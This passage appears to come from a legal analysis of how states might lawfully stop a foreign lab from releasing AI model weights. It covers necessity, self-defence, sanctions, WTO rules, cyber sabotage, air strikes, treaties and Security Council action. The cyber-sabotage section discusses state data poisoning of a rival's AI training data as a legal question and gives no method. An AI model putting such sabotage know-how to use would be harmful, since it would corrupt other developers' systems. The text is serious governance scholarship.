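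Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a wider duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. The precautionary principle calls for action against serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Their argument supports a duty to regulate at home more strongly than it supports a right to punish a foreign state that regulates less.

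A duty to prevent harm might not solve the timing problem either. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, although it must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk. By the same reasoning, a home state might not breach a duty to prevent AI-enabled attacks until someone carried one out. A duty to test models and warn other states would be more useful, because a government could breach it before a model is released. No such duty seems to exist yet for AI models.

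### Necessity

Necessity fits a release of model weights better than countermeasures do, because it does not require an earlier breach by another state. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously damage another state's essential interests or have contributed substantially to the peril. It may still have to pay compensation.

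In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground outside British waters and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission lists this as an example of necessity, although Britain offered no legal argument at the time.

Britain's 1967 bombing of the wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon resembles an attempt to stop a model release in that both involve a government acting quickly against a foreign company's property. But some of the tanker's oil was already in the sea, and burning the rest was a direct way to reduce the damage. To plead necessity under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an enforcer would have to show that a model was about to cause grave harm, that disrupting its release would prevent that harm, and that no lawful alternative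 existed. An available alternative, such as repairing software or negotiating, would rule out the plea even if it cost more. Stopping one release also might not remove the danger if a rival soon published a similar model.

In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The court still rejected Hungary's plea, partly because Hungary had helped to create the situation. The United States would face a similar objection if its own companies were publishing models with the same abilities as those it acted against.

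Necessity might excuse a brief operation against one server in an extreme case, but not an illegal military strike, because it cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on aggression.

### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some states and scholars take those words literally. Others accept force against an attack that is about to happen, and usually cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

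The United States and Britain now interpret imminence more broadly. They consider how likely and how serious the attack is, and whether a defender that waited would lose its last chance to prevent it. That approach seems to suit the release of weights, which a government can stop only before the upload. Critics reply that it would let states attack one another on the basis of predictions.

Even the broad view requires a coming armed attack. Moonshot's countdown meant that K3's release was imminent, but nobody could say who would later use the model, against whom, or whether the damage would be comparable to that of a military attack. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, addressing a related question in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, found it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

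### Sanctions on the releaser and on third parties

International law usually allows a state to freeze a foreign company's assets and stop its own citizens from dealing with the company, unless the state has promised otherwise in a trade or investment treaty. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary ban on intervention but did breach a treaty of friendship between the two countries.

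Many governments reject the view that international law permits unilateral sanctions. China and most developing countries have supported UN resolutions against unilateral coercive measures, and the General Assembly has repeatedly voted by large majorities for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. These resolutions do not bind the United States, but they make it harder to argue that states generally accept such sanctions as lawful.

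The legality of secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with the main target, is more doubtful. If the United States threatened a Singaporean hosting company's access to dollars, it could argue that it was only deciding who may use American banks. Since 1996, the European Union has rejected some of these sanctions as unlawful attempts to regulate foreigners abroad and has forbidden European companies to comply with them.

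The United States also could not defend the measure as a countermeasure against China if the measure broke an obligation to Singapore. According to the United Nations material on the Articles, an act directed at a third state does not qualify as a countermeasure, although a countermeasure may indirectly harm companies in that state.

Sanctions on individuals raise fewer legal difficulties. *Scenario 17*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes a hypothetical state that suffers cyber operations and asks its allies to impose travel bans and asset freezes on the perpetrators, and to take collective countermeasures against the perpetrators' state. A country can generally refuse entry to a laboratory's executives as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, so it avoids the dispute over whether allies may take countermeasures.

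### Chips, markets and the security exception

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to ban imports from or exports to one another, so restrictions on chips and on Chinese products may breach them. A government would normally defend such restrictions under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which permits "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, to arms and supplies for armed forces, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations".

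A WTO panel first interpreted this exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian road and rail freight crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied, and the United States argued that panels could not review such decisions. The panel rejected both arguments. It held that whether an emergency exists is an objective question, and that ordinary political or economic differences are not enough. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

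But once an emergency exists, a government has wide discretion. It must identify its security interests in good faith, and its measures need only be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

American limits on chips for China probably fit best under the exception for military supplies, since armed forces can use the same chips. A ban imposed only because a company had published weights would be harder to defend. Protecting the public from foreign attacks is an essential security interest under the panel's definition, but the United States would also have to show that the release had caused an emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency serious enough.

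The United States appealed those rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments. As a result, the rulings never took effect. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022 but does not appear to have obtained a ruling. A government that ignores WTO law may therefore face little more than retaliation, which it would have to expect anyway.

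*Traffic in Transit* could also affect secondary sanctions. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggests that the ruling might matter in a challenge to American penalties on foreign companies that use property confiscated by Cuba.

Bans on government use are the easiest to defend. The general trade rules largely exempt purchases for governments' own use, and China has not joined the separate WTO agreement that opens such purchases to foreign suppliers. Blocking an app may raise questions under the WTO's agreement on services, which has a similar security exception.

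### Cyber sabotage

Corn and Jensen argue that the United States could lawfully sabotage some Chinese AI projects. They focus on data poisoning, or corrupting the data used to train a model. They doubt that this would usually count as a use of force, though other cyber operations might. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges. A program that destroyed thousands of AI chips would raise the same question.

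Even without using force, a state may not intervene in another state's affairs. Intervention means coercing a state on matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. Corn and Jensen argue that when an operation corrupts data, its purpose matters more than whether the data is private or public. Corrupting data to dictate China's decisions might be coercive, but a carefully limited operation that only slowed a project might not be.

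This distinction complicates deterrence, because secret sabotage might be lawful but would not influence other developers. If the United States instead announced that it would sabotage Chinese laboratories until China banned open releases, the operation would look much more like coercion.

Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, takes a fairly permissive view that many governments do not share. France holds that a state-run cyberattack on French systems can violate its sovereignty even if it is not coercive. On that view, sabotaging a laboratory would probably need a legal excuse, and if the release was lawful, the enforcer could not justify the sabotage as a countermeasure. Britain accepts the ban on intervention but denies that sovereignty adds a separate rule against cyber operations.

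### Air strikes

Bombing a data centre in another country is a use of force, and an enforcer would probably have to justify it as self-defence. In 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A claim of self-defence would be even weaker for an attack on a laboratory that planned to publish software than for one on a reactor that might produce material for a bomb.

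States nevertheless claim a broad right to self-defence. The United States told the UN Security Council that its June 2025 strikes on Iran were collective self-defence, and the Council, where the United States has a veto, did not penalise it. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that a state won't attack just because doing so would be illegal, though illegality could make the state's allies less willing to help.

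The law of armed conflict would also limit what the attacker could hit. Just Security explains that this law applied to Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres regardless of whether Iran had a right to use force. Iran began an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombing them. An American strike on a Chinese company's servers in Thailand could begin one with Thailand, unless the Thai government consented. The servers would be a lawful target only if they contributed effectively to military action, and a plan to publish a commercial model would not normally be enough.

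### What a treaty would change

A treaty could make an unauthorised release a breach, which could allow other members to take countermeasures. To let them act before the weights were public, it would also have to create earlier duties, such as testing models, notifying the others and pausing while they reviewed the results. If a member refused to let inspectors test a model, the others could then respond while the developer still had the only copies. The treaty could also set its own penalties, so that members would not have to rely on the general law of countermeasures.

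A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. Members could still use retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) against an outsider, but they could not treat its release of model weights as a breach of the treaty. The MIRI draft agreement's provision for force against non-members would therefore need a separate legal basis. Even among members, the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty, so advance permission to use force could be challenged.

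Members might also leave the treaty. Finke points out that a treaty with no exit clause generally allows withdrawal only if the members intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A member might claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for instance if an outsider had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Other members could dispute this. States still disagree about whether North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

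### The Security Council

The Security Council could bind states that had not joined a treaty. If it found that certain releases threatened international peace, it could order every UN member to prevent them, and it could impose sanctions or authorise force. It issued a similar order in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A new resolution could require governments to control the publication of weights for models with specified dangerous abilities. A government that refused would be in breach of its legal obligations, and enforcers could respond to that breach.

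Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. China and the United States could each block any measure against their own laboratories. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions or force. Council action is therefore most plausible against a smaller country that none of the five would protect, or as a general rule that both the United States and China want.
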